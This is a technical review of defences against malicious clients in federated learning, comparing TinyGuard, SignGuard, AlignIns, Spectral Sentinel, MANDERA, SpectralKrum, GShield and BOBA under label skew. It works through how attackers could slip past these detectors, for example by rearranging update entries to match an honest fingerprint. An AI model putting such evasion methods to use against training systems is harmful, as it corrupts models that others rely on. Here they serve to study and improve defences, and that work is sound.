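Even when the honest values lie on one side, the distance formula can hide the difference because it adds up components with very different scales. For example, suppose an update has 60,000 entries, about as many as a small convolutional network has parameters, each with an absolute size of 0.001, and 51% of them are positive. The L1 norm is then 60 and the L2 norm is 0.245. The table compares this update with its sign-flipped version and with another honest client's update, whose entries are all 5% larger.

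| Component | Honest update | Signs flipped | Honest, entries 5% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 60 | 60 | 63 |
| L2 norm | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.257 |
| Largest absolute entry | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00105 |
| Mean | 0.00002 | −0.00002 | 0.000021 |
| Variance | 0.0000010 | 0.0000010 | 0.0000011 |
| Skewness | −0.04 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Layer shares, sparsity, top-k concentration | – | no change | no change |
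| Distance from the first fingerprint | 0 | 0.08 | 3.0 |

The harmless difference moves the fingerprint almost 40 times as far as the attack does. Even flipping the skewness from −1 to 1 would move the fingerprint by only 2. The imbalance tends to grow with model size, because the L1 norm can be up to √d times the L2 norm, while no layer share can exceed 1. As written, the detector is close to a test of the L1 norm alone.

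The remedy is to divide each component by its spread across clients before combining them. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) does this with the 22 features of its detector, FedMAST. If honest skewness had a median of −0.04 and a MAD of 0.01, a flipped value of 0.04 would then stand out at 8 MADs from the median. TinyGuard's published formulas don't include this step, though its code might.

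Sign flipping may also change an update's size. Mahdavi and colleagues define a sign flip as multiplication by any negative number, but don't state which number they used. A factor of −5 would raise the L1 norm from 60 to 300, which the detector should flag.

### High accuracy without detection

Mahdavi and colleagues tested TinyGuard with 50 clients and label skew on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They used a small convolutional network and two vision transformers. ViT-Lite trains from scratch. ViT-Small has 22 million parameters, but clients train only adapters, small added matrices with 220,000 parameters in total. With 20% of clients malicious, the shared model reached these accuracies:

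| Model and data | Random noise | Sign flipping | Fivefold scaling | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 97.7% | 95.3% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Convolutional network, Fashion-MNIST | 79.6% | 78.3% | 78.8% | 78.9% |
| ViT-Lite, MNIST | 75.0% | 74.4% | 74.8% | 75.7% |
| ViT-Lite, Fashion-MNIST | 74.7% | 73.7% | 70.8% | 75.4% |
| ViT-Small with adapters, Fashion-MNIST | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% | 71.2% |

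On average over the four attacks, TinyGuard beat Krum in all five settings. It beat the trimmed mean by less than a point with the convolutional network and trailed it by up to about two points with the transformers. Mahdavi and colleagues did not test backdoor attacks, which they leave for future work.

High accuracy under sign flipping is weak evidence that the detector found the malicious clients. If honest clients send roughly g and the other 20% send −g, the plain average is 0.8g − 0.2g = 0.6g, which is shorter than g but points in the same direction. Xu, Huang and colleagues ran this attack on MNIST with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, and identically distributed data in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021). Plain averaging reached 98.4% accuracy, compared with 99.2% without an attack. TinyGuard's accuracy tables don't include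 plain averaging, so they don't show how much the filter contributed.

TinyGuard also varies one setting at a time in a set of MNIST runs where 20% of clients flip the signs of their updates. It reports a measure called "detection precision" for these runs.

| Setting | Accuracy | Detection precision |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 50 clients, λ = 2.5, α = 0.5 | 67.8% | 0.800 |
| λ = 5 | 69.8% | 0.798 |
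| λ = 10 | 68.9% | 0.800 |
| 100 clients | 80.8% | 0.801 |
| 150 clients | 82.7% | 0.801 |
| α = 0.25 | 64.6% | 0.811 |
| α = 0.1 | 30.6% | 0.810 |

Mahdavi and colleagues treat the stable precision as a sign that the method doesn't need careful tuning, but they never define precision. In the usual sense, a precision of 0.80 means that four in five rejected clients were malicious, which would be a good result. But it would be odd for this share to stay the same when the threshold quadruples, because a higher threshold rejects fewer clients and would normally change the proportion of them that are malicious.

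The share of honest clients is also 0.80. If "detection precision" means the share of all clients that the detector classifies correctly, a detector that rejects nobody scores exactly 0.80. If it means the share of accepted clients that are honest, a detector that rejects clients at random scores about 0.80 at any threshold. Either reading would explain the flat results and would mean that TinyGuard hardly detected sign flipping. This is an inference from the numbers, but it agrees with the algebra of the sign flip. The false positive rate and miss rate would show whether it is correct, but the paper reports neither.

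The baseline's accuracy was only 67.8%, while the main results give 95.3% for the same dataset, attack, number of clients and share of attackers. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but the main runs may have used milder skew or longer training.

Mahdavi and colleagues attribute the 30.6% accuracy at α = 0.1 to the difficulty of learning from very skewed data, not to the defence. But in MNIST experiments by Allouah and colleagues, plain averaging without attackers reached 98% at the same α. The set-ups differed, so the comparison is loose, but skew alone need not reduce accuracy this much.

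### An attacker who knows the fingerprint

Mahdavi and colleagues also simulated an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. The attacker looks for an update that matches an honest fingerprint and also points in a harmful direction v, by minimising

λₛ·‖φ(g) − φ(g_honest)‖² − λₐ·cos(g, v)

over all updates g of the same length as the honest one. A larger λₛ gives more weight to stealth. With λₛ = 0.1, the search found an update whose cosine with v was 0.33, with a mean squared fingerprint error of 0.000106. With λₛ = 1, the error fell to 0.000009 and the cosine to 0.098. At the highest weights the cosine was 0.071, so the update was almost perpendicular to the harmful direction. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that the fingerprint makes it "mathematically impossible" to be both stealthy and effective.

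A failed search can't prove this. The attacker used a form of gradient descent, which can stop at a poor solution, and parts of the fingerprint give it little guidance. The sparsity measure, for example, counts entries below a cutoff, so a small change to the update usually leaves the count the same.

An attacker can find better solutions without a search. It can compute an honest update from its own data and then rearrange the entries within each layer, putting the largest where v is largest, the second largest where v is second largest, and so on. The rearranged update has exactly the same fingerprint as the honest one, because none of the fingerprint's components depends on the order of the entries within a layer.

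Suppose an honest layer is (0.3, −0.1, −0.4, 0.2) and the harmful direction is v = (−2, 1, 3, −4). The honest layer points almost directly away from v (cosine −0.90). Rearranging its entries as (−0.1, 0.2, 0.3, −0.4) raises the cosine to 0.97. In a large network, rearranging each layer this way brings the cosine close to 1 if the entries of v are distributed within and across layers much like those of the honest update. The rearrangement would usually change the singular values of a layer's weight matrix, which some other detectors use.

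### Counting signs

SignGuard, the detector that Xu and colleagues proposed in 2021, measures the proportions of positive, negative and zero entries in an update. These proportions don't depend on the update's norm, so they stay the same if an honest client multiplies a single gradient by a larger step size.

The method grew out of an analysis of the "A Little Is Enough" attack. The attackers estimate the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of the honest values for each parameter and send μⱼ − z·σⱼ. If μⱼ = 0.001, σⱼ = 0.005 and z = 0.3, they send −0.0005, which is 0.3 standard deviations from the mean but has the opposite sign. The standard deviation often exceeds the mean, so a small z can turn many positive entries negative without making the update an outlier.

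SignGuard applies two filters and keeps only clients that pass both:

1. The length filter accepts an update if its length is between 0.1 and 3 times the median length.
2. The sign filter picks 10% of the parameters at random and computes each update's proportions of positive, negative and zero entries there. A clustering algorithm groups clients with similar proportions, and the filter accepts the largest group.

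The server then shortens any accepted update that is longer than the median and averages the results.

Xu and colleagues measured how many client updates SignGuard kept when training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with identically distributed data. Against the "A Little Is Enough" attack, it kept 95% of honest updates and no malicious ones. Against sign flipping, it kept 69% of honest updates and 39% of malicious ones. Its false positive rate (31%) and miss rate (39%) against sign flipping add up to 70%, compared with 100% for random guessing.

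A sign flip swaps the proportions of positive and negative entries. If 70% of an honest update's entries are positive, only 30% are positive in the flipped update, so it stands out. In ResNet-18 the two proportions are nearly equal, so swapping them changes little. SignGuard therefore responds more strongly to sign flips in some networks than in others.

The SignGuard-Sim variant adds the cosine similarity between each update and an estimate of the correct gradient. It kept only 10% of the sign-flipped updates, but it also rejected 24% of the honest ones. The experiments on skewed data cover only this variant and compare accuracy, so they do not show whether sign proportions alone stay stable across honest clients with different classes.

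### Comparing directions

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) presents AlignIns, a defence against backdoors. AlignIns uses the direction of an update instead of its size, because a backdoor attacker can easily give its update an ordinary size.

The server computes two numbers for each client. The first is the cosine between the client's update and the vector of current model parameters. The second is the fraction of the client's large entries whose sign matches the sign most clients sent for that parameter. Only the 30% of entries with the largest absolute values count, so that the many small, noisy ones don't dominate the measure.

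A sign flip reverses the sign of the cosine and turns an agreement of 80% into 20%. The flip goes undetected only if honest cosines are near 0 and honest agreement is near one half. The agreement measure also changes under the rearrangement that defeats TinyGuard's fingerprint, because it depends on which parameter each entry belongs to. However, it is not strictly a statistic of a single update, since the majority signs come from the whole group.

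The server rejects a client if either number lies more than one standard deviation above or below the median. If honest values follow a normal distribution, each check rejects about 32% of honest clients, and two independent checks together reject about 53%. Subramanian and colleagues measured false positive rates between 52% and 65% for AlignIns.

A looser limit can allow a backdoor attack to succeed. In tests on CIFAR-10 with label skew, the attack success rate was about 2% with the default limit of one standard deviation. With a limit of two, it rose to 57% for a simple backdoor and 81% for a backdoor that keeps the malicious model close to the shared model. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the looser limit worked about as well as the default.

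Another experiment measures what each part of AlignIns contributes against the simple backdoor. The figures are attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with skewed data (α = 0.5).

| Parts in use | Identical distributions | Label skew |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the model | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Agreement with majority signs | 2.9% | 94.1% |
| Both | 2.0% | 47.0% |
| Both, plus a limit on length | 2.4% | 1.7% |

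When clients' data are identically distributed, either measure alone is enough. Under label skew, the two together fail unless the server also shortens accepted updates to the median length. Much of the protection therefore comes from limiting each client's influence, as sceptics of detection recommend.

Xu, Zhang and Hu also tested two attackers who know the method. In one attack, each malicious client copies the signs of a random honest update. In the other, it adopts the majority sign everywhere, which gives it a suspicious 100% agreement. Both attacks had success rates below 3%. But neither attacker aims for the median value of both measures, which is the safest target under a rule that rejects deviations in either direction.

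### Honest differences that move each statistic

Honest clients can send updates of different sizes. When clients take several local steps, one with more data may take more steps and end up farther from the shared model. Label skew also affects update size, because opposing class gradients cancel in a balanced dataset and leave a shorter update, as in the earlier example with two parameters. Norms and variance would therefore change even if all clients had equally good data.

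Data quality may also affect the size of an update. *FedNoisy* (2023), a set of benchmarks for federated learning with wrong labels, found that label noise made the shared model move farther in each round, whether the clients' data were identically distributed or skewed. The experiment measured the combined update from all participating clients. If the same holds for single clients, an honest hospital with careless record-keeping would send unusually large updates.

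Layer shares don't depend on overall size, but they should vary when skew affects some layers more than others. *PLayer-FL* (2025) compared how different clients' models transform the same inputs. After one pass through the training data, the early layers were still similar across clients, but the later ones had diverged. *FedFA* (2022) argues mathematically that both label skew and differences in the inputs cause divergence in updates to the classifier, the final layer. Neither paper measured layer shares directly, but the final layer's share seems the most likely to differ between honest clients.

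The effect of label skew on signs follows from the formula for the final layer. For one example, the gradient for the weights of class c is (p_c − y_c)·R, where p_c is the predicted probability of class c, y_c is 1 if c is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and R is the vector of features from the previous layer. Common activation functions never make R negative, and *CADIS* (2023), a method for grouping clients with similar data, also assumes this in its analysis of the layer. An example of class 8 therefore produces gradients that are zero or positive for the other classes' weights and zero or negative for its own. If there are ten classes and a client holds only class 8, about 90% of its non-zero gradients in this layer are positive. A client with all ten classes sends a more even mix of signs.

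This can shift SignGuard's sign proportions and the mean and skewness in TinyGuard's fingerprint. The shift may be small over the whole update, since the final layer of a ten-class ResNet-18 has only 5,120 of the network's roughly 11 million weights. Sign proportions could therefore be fairly stable under label skew in large networks, but they are least sensitive to sign flips when an update has equal numbers of positive and negative entries.

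Sparsity and top-k concentration depend on how much of the network a client's data use. For example, in a language model with a separate input vector for each word, the gradient is zero for the vector of any word that a client never uses. An honest client with a narrow vocabulary would therefore have a sparser and more concentrated update than others.

Label skew can mislead AlignIns's measures because the class mix determines the direction of an honest gradient. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) compared the gradients of 250 simulated clients with the gradient on all their data combined. The less balanced a client's labels were, the farther its gradient was from the combined one. A client that holds mostly rare classes may therefore disagree with the majority on many of its largest entries, and AlignIns would reject it for the same reason it rejects an attacker.

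## The case for statistics of the whole group: spectra, rankings and clusters

Label skew changes what each honest client sends, so it changes most statistics of a single update. It may affect statistics of the whole group less. Honest updates could differ from one another and still have a predictable distribution, much as the heights of a thousand adults follow a familiar curve even though any one adult's height is hard to guess. A server could then look for attacks that distort this distribution.

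### The spectrum of pure noise

*Spectral Sentinel* (Mishra, 2025) takes the expected shape from random matrix theory, which describes large matrices of random numbers. The server stacks the n updates of a round, each with d entries, into an n × d matrix G and computes C = GᵀG/n. Each eigenvalue of C is the average squared component of the updates along one direction, and the largest corresponds to the direction in which they extend most.

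If all entries of G are independent, with mean 0 and the same variance σ², the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko-Pastur law when n and d are large. Let γ = d/n. Apart from zeros, the eigenvalues lie between λ₋ = σ²(1 − √γ)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √γ)², with density

ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πσ²γλ).

With 100 clients, 400 parameters and unit variance, γ is 4. At least 300 eigenvalues are zero because 100 updates span at most 100 directions. The rest lie between about 1 and 9. The law depends only on the dimensions and σ². If honest updates followed it regardless of the clients' data, their spectrum would meet the invariance requirement almost perfectly.

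Spectral Sentinel checks for departures from the law in four steps:

1. The server computes the eigenvalues and fits γ and σ² to them. For large models it first compresses G to a few hundred rows.
2. A goodness-of-fit test, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, finds the largest gap between the observed share of eigenvalues below any given value and the share that the law predicts.
3. A tail test counts the eigenvalues that exceed λ₊ by more than a set tolerance.
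4. If the gap is above a threshold, or the count is above the assumed number f of malicious clients, the server picks out suspicious clients and averages the others. Otherwise it keeps everyone.

The published algorithm names the step that picks out suspicious clients but does not define it.

Mishra reports detection rates between 96.3% and 98.1% when 10% to 49% of clients are malicious, with a false positive rate of 2.0% in every setting. In a comparison over 12 attacks with 40% malicious clients, the method averaged 78.4% accuracy. The four best competing methods all averaged 63.4%, and four others all averaged 58.4%, which is surprising for methods that work so differently. The detection experiments varied the share of malicious clients but not the skew in clients' data.

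### Two honest groups and an outlying eigenvalue

The central theorem of *Spectral Sentinel* states that honest updates follow the Marchenko-Pastur law as long as the variance of each entry stays below a bound. But the law requires independent entries of equal variance, which such a bound does not guarantee.

Unequal variances alone can make the law's predictions wrong. Suppose that half of the 400 parameters have unit variance and the other half never change. The non-zero eigenvalues then run from about 0.17 to 5.83, but the law predicts 0.5 to 4.5 when applied with the average variance of 0.5. Real updates are much more uneven. In *MANDERA*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) found gradient entries on scales from 10⁻⁴ to 10³ in a small network for classifying clothing.

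Dependence between entries matters too. Suppose that 50 honest clients send a vector v plus noise and the other 50 send −v plus noise, where the noise is independent with unit variance and v has squared length 8. If v is spread evenly over the 400 parameters, it shifts each one by only 0.14. Each entry then has variance 1.02, so the theorem's condition holds.

Along v, the average squared component is 1 + 8 = 9, while in every perpendicular direction it is 1. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, calculate how one such direction affects the spectrum. If its variance ℓ is at most 1 + √γ, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the noise range. Above that threshold, one eigenvalue separates from the rest and settles near

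ℓ + γℓ/(ℓ − 1).

Here the threshold is 3, and the eigenvalue is about 9 + 4·9/8 = 13.5. The noise eigenvalues end at 9, so this one is a clear outlier even though there is no attacker.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, prove the same threshold and formula for complex Gaussian data with at least as many samples as dimensions. Baik and Silverstein cover real data and the case of more dimensions than samples, which is usual in federated learning. The formula also applies to two groups at ±v if the noise is Gaussian, although this is not exactly their model, because the outlier's position then depends only on the average squared component along v. The formula is accurate even at modest sizes. In simulations with 200 samples of 100 dimensions, Baik and Silverstein found largest eigenvalues of 4.66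 and 4.71, where the formula gives 4.67.

The example with unchanging parameters refutes Mishra's theorem, but the outlier does not, because the theorem concerns the overall distribution of eigenvalues and one among hundreds hardly changes it. The two groups do show that an outlying eigenvalue is not evidence of an attack, since label skew can produce several. The class-mixture formula allows honest updates from clients with ten classes to differ along nine independent directions, each of which can add an outlier.

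An attack can create the same outlier eigenvalue, so the two-world argument applies here too. If every honest client sends v plus noise, and nearly half of the clients are attackers who flip the signs of their updates, the server receives practically the same matrix as from the two honest groups.

The example also shows how sensitive spectra can be. The squared distance between two clients averages 800 within a group and 832 across groups, with a standard deviation of about 57, so pairwise distances hardly separate the groups. The eigenvalue makes the split obvious because it combines the small differences from all clients and parameters. However, spectra respond to honest groups as readily as to malicious ones.

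### What the spectral tests can detect

Attackers alone cannot reach the threshold of Spectral Sentinel's tail test. Mishra notes in the proof that f malicious clients add at most f outlying eigenvalues, but the test triggers only when there are more than f. If the attackers all send the same vector, they add just one. Honest clients with ten classes might add nine, which is enough to trigger the test when the server expects three attackers. The goodness-of-fit test responds weakly to single outliers, since moving one of 100 non-zero eigenvalues changes the observed share by only 0.01.

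Neither test detects sign flipping if the server follows the published formula. The matrix C is the average of g·gᵀ over the clients' updates g, and replacing g with −g leaves that product unchanged, so an attacker who exactly flips its update leaves every eigenvalue the same. Subtracting the average update first would make flippers visible, but they would look like a second honest group. The code may include this subtraction, since Mishra's proof works with deviations from the average.

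The paper's formula for the edges also uses n/d instead of d/n. With 100 clients and 400 parameters, this puts the upper edge at 2.25 rather than 9, so most honest eigenvalues would count as outliers. The algorithm fits the ratio to the data, so this error may not have affected the experiments.

Mishra also claims that no method that uses only the updates can reliably detect attackers once σ²f² reaches 0.25, where f is now the fraction of malicious clients. But multiplying every update by ten makes σ² a hundred times larger without making attackers harder to find, so a fixed value of σ²f² can't be a fundamental limit unless the updates have a standard scale.

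Strangely, adding random noise for differential privacy, a technique that hides individual contributions, appeared to improve detection above the supposed limit. Below the limit, the noise lowered detection slightly, from 96.7% to 94.5% in the easiest range. Above it, the version with noise detected 82.5% of attacks, while the results table lists "Impossible" for the version without noise. Mishra attributes this improvement to noise disrupting coordination between attackers.

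Noise that affects all clients alike cannot make an undetectable attack detectable. The server could add such noise itself and then run the test, so by the data-processing inequality, any separation possible with noise must also be possible without it. The reported result may instead arise because the attacks in the experiment were weaker than those in the theorem, or because only honest clients added the noise, an advantage that disappears once attackers add it too. Noise could also improve a badly matched test by making the variances more equal, which brings honest updates closer to the Marchenko-Pastur law, in which case detection was already possible without the noise. The 82.5% figure also comes without a false positive rate.

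### Ranking clients parameter by parameter

MANDERA uses ranks so that parameters with larger values don't count more than others. For each parameter, the server ranks the clients from the largest value to the smallest. It then computes the mean and standard deviation of each client's ranks over all parameters.

Suppose eight honest clients nearly agree on every parameter, and two attackers both send the negative of the honest average. The attackers tie for last place (rank 9.5) where the honest values are positive, and for first place (rank 1.5) where the honest values are negative. If half of the honest values are positive, every client has a mean rank of 5.5, but the standard deviation of the ranks is 4.0 for the attackers and 2.5 for the honest clients. SignGuard's sign proportions would miss this attack because half of the attackers' values are also positive.

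The server uses K-means clustering to split the clients into two groups by these two numbers, and treats the smaller group as malicious. Zhu and colleagues prove that as the batch size and the number of parameters grow, the honest clients' numbers converge to one point and the attackers' generally converge to another. Their results cover random noise, sign flipping and the "A Little Is Enough" attack, apart from special coincidences.

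The proof assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution and that different parameters vary independently. To support the second assumption, Zhu and colleagues tested 100,000 random pairs of parameters and found almost no sign of correlation. That test can easily miss the structure in the two-group example. Any two parameters there have a correlation of about 0.02 in absolute value, far below the sampling error of roughly 0.1 with 100 clients, but these small correlations together produce the eigenvalue at 13.5.

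In experiments with 100 clients, 5 to 30 of them malicious, MANDERA found nearly all attackers when the data were identically distributed. On MNIST, final accuracy was between 98.35% and 98.51%, compared with 98.45% without an attack. The method rejected some honest clients in sign-flipping attacks with few malicious clients. Zhu and colleagues explain that honest gradients approach zero late in training, so flipping their signs changes little.

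Their test with heterogeneous data divided handwritten digits by writer, with about five writers per client. Accuracy under attack stayed between 97.6% and 98.2%, compared with 98.1% without an attack. This split makes handwriting differ between clients, but the mix of digits may not differ much, so the result is only weak evidence about performance under label skew.

Label skew could easily make an honest client's ranks look like an attacker's. Suppose one of ten honest clients holds a rare class whose gradient opposes the other nine on every parameter. That client ranks first or last on every parameter, so its ranks have a standard deviation of up to 4.5, more extreme than the sign flippers above. The clustering step makes this worse because it always forms two groups, so the server rejects some clients even when all are honest. Zhu and colleagues consider such mistakes mostly harmless.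 That is true when clients have interchangeable data, but otherwise rejecting the smaller group could remove the only examples of a class.

Like TinyGuard's fingerprint, the two numbers don't depend on which parameter each value belongs to. An attacker can therefore choose values within the honest range, high for parameters it wants to increase and low for those it wants to decrease, in proportions that match an honest client's mean and standard deviation.

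### Learning the shape from earlier rounds

The server can also learn the expected shape from previous rounds instead of deriving it from theory. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, assume that honest updates stay close to a low-dimensional subspace that the training has already followed. Their server keeps the last 50 combined updates, drops the longest and shortest, and extracts up to 50 principal directions, which form the columns of a matrix U. It projects each new update g onto these directions and uses Krum's distance rule to select several updates. It then discards any whose part outside the subspace,

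‖g − UUᵀg‖,

is longer than nearly all the corresponding values for past combined updates.

The threshold looks too strict for skewed data. Combining updates averages out much of what is specific to each client, so a single honest update will tend to have a larger part outside the subspace than a combined update does. If no update passes, the server uses only the one with the smallest part outside the subspace.

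Tripathi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with strong label skew (α = 0.1). The server sampled ten clients per round. The figures below are for two attackers and show accuracy averaged over all training rounds, so they are lower than final accuracies. Multi-Krum selects several updates with Krum's distance rule and does not use a subspace. In the last column, the attackers know the method and keep their harmful updates within the subspace as far as possible.

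| Method | No attack | Sign flipping | Label flipping | Attack on the subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpectralKrum | 44.5% | 49.7% | 39.0% | 49.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7% | 50.9% | 50.4% | 51.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 39.6% |

SpectralKrum beat the geometric median only under the attack designed against subspaces, and Multi-Krum did slightly better against that attack. The subspace therefore seems to have added little. It may have done harm, since SpectralKrum scored 13 points lower than the geometric median with no attacker present. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge the method's failures and explain, for example, that the updates of label flippers can lie in the same subspace as honest ones. They tested only one level of skew, so it is unclear whether the method does better when clients' data differ less.

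*GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds contain no attackers. In each of these rounds, the server computes the cosine similarities between clients' final-layer gradients, splits the clients into two groups with K-means, and records the mean and standard deviation of the similarities in the larger, denser group. It then averages these over the rounds to get a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. In later rounds, the server accepts a client with similarity s only if |s − μ|/σ is below a threshold.

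All clients are assumed to be honest in the opening rounds, yet the server leaves the smaller group out of this baseline as outliers or "low-quality" updates. An honest client with a rare class mix may fall into that group and later fail the test for the same reason. The baseline may also go out of date if the similarities between honest clients change as the model learns.

Sameera K. M. and colleagues tested GShield against label flipping with 5% to 25% malicious clients and moderate skew (α = 0.5). They measured recall on the attacked class, which is the share of its test examples that the model classifies correctly. With 25% malicious clients and five attack-free rounds, recall on a network traffic dataset was 77% with GShield and below 1% with every other method. On handwritten digits, it was 98% with GShield and 87% with the next-best method. With 15 attack-free rounds, GShield's recall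 fell to 62% and 88% on these two datasets, though it rose on the other two. More attack-free rounds should give a better baseline, so the decline is consistent with the baseline going out of date, but it could have other causes.

The competing methods also trained without attackers in the opening rounds, but only GShield used those rounds as a reference. Its advantage may therefore come mainly from the assumption that early clients are trustworthy. The experiments test only one value of α and report no false positive rates, so they can't show how many unusual honest clients GShield rejects as skew grows.

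### Honest clients in several clusters

Ghosh, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Federated Learning in a Heterogeneous Environment*, assume that honest clients fall into K clusters and that those in the same cluster draw data from the same distribution. They train a separate model for each cluster. Each client first trains its own model to completion and sends it to the server. The server clusters these models with a version of K-means that is less sensitive to outliers, then uses robust aggregation within each cluster.

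In the two-group example, this approach would aim to produce one model for the clients at +v and another for those at −v, instead of treating their difference as suspicious. It does not try to identify all attackers, so some will end up in each cluster, where robust aggregation limits their influence.

The theory requires cluster centres to be at least a constant times σ√K apart, where σ is now the noise in the clients' models. It also requires the initial grouping to be better than a random guess. For two Gaussian clusters centred at θ and −θ, the algorithm places every honest client correctly with high probability if the distance between centres is of order σ√(log m) for m clients. The first version of this guarantee tolerates only a malicious fraction of order 1/d, which is too small to be useful for large models. A version with a stronger filter tolerates a malicious fraction of up to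 one sixteenth in any dimension, but makes some errors.

Each honest cluster must also outnumber the attackers, because all of them might join it. With 20 attackers, a cluster of 30 honest clients is large enough, since the attackers make up at most 40% of the combined group. In a cluster of 15 they could make up 57%, and the guarantee fails. If only one hospital treats a certain disease, it forms a cluster of one, and a single attacker is enough to remove its protection.

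Ghosh and colleagues simulated 100 clients in five clusters, starting with 60% of the honest clients correctly grouped. Ordinary K-means still misplaced about 40% of them at the end, while the robust version reduced the errors quickly. In a test on Yahoo search data with 30% of the simulated clients malicious, the error of the estimated cluster models was 0.125 with the robust method and 0.256 without it. However, they built the four clusters in this test by linking similar queries and removing small groups, so the result shows that the method can recover clear clusters but doesn't show that real clients form them.

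Label skew often doesn't separate clients into distinct groups. When experimenters draw class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, the proportions vary continuously, so by the class-mixture formula the honest updates fill the space between the class gradients. When the Dirichlet parameter α is very small, most clients hold few classes and clusters may appear, but at moderate α any boundary between clusters is arbitrary. Ghosh and colleagues did not test such populations.

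## The case for separating shared class gradients from each client's label mix

Label skew makes honest updates differ in a predictable way, even when they form no clusters. In the class-mixture formula, only the class proportions vary between honest clients. With C classes, the proportions add up to one, so C − 1 numbers describe every difference between these clients, even if their updates have millions of entries. A server could estimate these numbers, use them to compare clients with similar data, or have clients train in a way that removes their effect.

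### The shape of honest updates

With two classes, the expected honest updates lie on the line segment between the two class gradients. With three, they fill a triangle. With C classes, they fill a simplex, a shape with one corner per class, which lies in a flat subspace of C − 1 dimensions. Bao and He checked this on the ten digits of MNIST. When clients had skewed labels, most of the variation between their gradients fell in nine directions. When the data was identically distributed, the variation was small and didn't favour any direction.

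Suppose a model has three parameters and two classes, A and B, with class gradients (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Two honest clients have opposite label mixes, so the centre of their updates is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The table compares these clients with three possible attackers. For each update, the last column gives the class proportions that would produce the nearest point on the line through the two class gradients.

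| Client | Update | Distance from centre | Distance from line | Implied mix of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 90% A | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.57 | 0 | 90%, 10% |
| Honest, 10% A | (0.1, 0.9, 0) | 0.57 | 0 | 10%, 90% |
| Attacker who changes the third parameter | (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50%, 50% |
| Attacker who exaggerates class A | (2, −1, 0) | 2.12 | 0 | 200%, −100% |
| Attacker who poses as a client with only A | (1, 0, 0) | 0.71 | 0 | 100%, 0% |

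A rule that rejects the updates farthest from the centre would reject both honest clients before the first attacker. The distance from the line is 0 for both honest clients and 0.3 for that attacker. Changing the label mix only moves an update along the line, so this distance doesn't respond to it. The implied mix exposes the second attacker, because no client can hold −100% of a class. The third attacker's update is identical to the one an honest client with only class A would send.

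### Estimating the mix with BOBA

In practice the server must find the subspace from updates that include malicious ones, which can easily distort the results of ordinary fitting methods. In an example from Bao and He, n honest gradients lie on the horizontal axis between −1 and 1, and a single malicious gradient at (100n, 100n) tilts the fitted line to about 45 degrees.

Their method, BOBA, needs a few labelled examples of each class on the server. It works as follows, where n is the number of clients and f is the largest number of attackers the server prepares for:

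1. The server computes one gradient per class from its own examples and fits a first subspace to them.
2. It selects the n − f client updates closest to the subspace, fits a new subspace to those, and repeats until the result settles. This took three to five fits per round on average.
3. It projects every client update and every class gradient onto the subspace, which means replacing each with the nearest point there.
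4. For each client, it finds the proportions that add up to one and reproduce the projected update from the projected class gradients.
5. It rejects clients with any proportion below a negative threshold, p_min, and averages the remaining projected updates. If fewer than n − f clients pass, it keeps the n − f whose lowest proportion is highest.

The last two steps require the server examples. Client updates can reveal the subspace but not its corners, because there may be no client with only one class.

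BOBA projects updates onto the subspace rather than rejecting clients that are far from it, and it identifies attackers only through the test for impossible label mixes. The attacker at (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0) and passes the final test, but the projection removes the harmful part of its update. With ten classes, an attacker can influence the result in only nine directions, however large the model is.

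The threshold has to be below zero because estimation errors can give an honest client a slightly negative proportion for a class it has no examples of. Bao and He used −0.5 in their experiments, which is generous enough that, with ten classes, an attacker can claim −50% for each of nine classes and 550% for the tenth and still pass.

### What BOBA guarantees

Bao and He prove that, with high probability, the distance between BOBA's result and the true expected mean of the honest updates is at most

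[1 + 2·√(1/(n − 2f) + r²/σ²)·√h]·e + 2β·(1 + C·|p_min|)·(√C·e_s + r_s).

h is the number of honest clients, and β is the fraction of all clients that are malicious. The sampling noise is e for honest updates and e_s for the server's class gradients. The largest distance from the honest mean is r for an expected client update and r_s for a class gradient. σ measures how well every group of n − 2f honest clients covers all directions of the subspace.

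The first term shrinks to zero as clients get more data, and the second is zero if there are no attackers. Krum and the median lack this property, since they can favour the larger of two honest groups. Part of the second term is unavoidable, because mimic attackers can change the average class proportions by up to 2β, summed over all classes.

The bound is loose at the settings Bao and He used. In their MNIST test, 15 of 115 clients were malicious, so even with perfect class gradients the second term is 2 · 0.13 · 6 = 1.6 times r_s. The result can therefore satisfy the bound and still be farther from the honest mean than any single class gradient is. With a threshold of zero, the factor would be 0.26 instead of 1.6.

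The guarantee also requires that any n − 2f honest clients determine the whole subspace. If f clients are malicious and n − f are honest, the subspace must stay the same when any f honest clients are removed, so each class needs at least f + 1 honest clients that hold it. If only one hospital treats a certain disease, the condition fails as soon as the server allows for one attacker. Bao and He's MNIST test narrowly met the condition, which required at least 18 honest clients per class under its settings. About 20 of the 100 honest clients held each class, because most clients held two.

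### How BOBA performed

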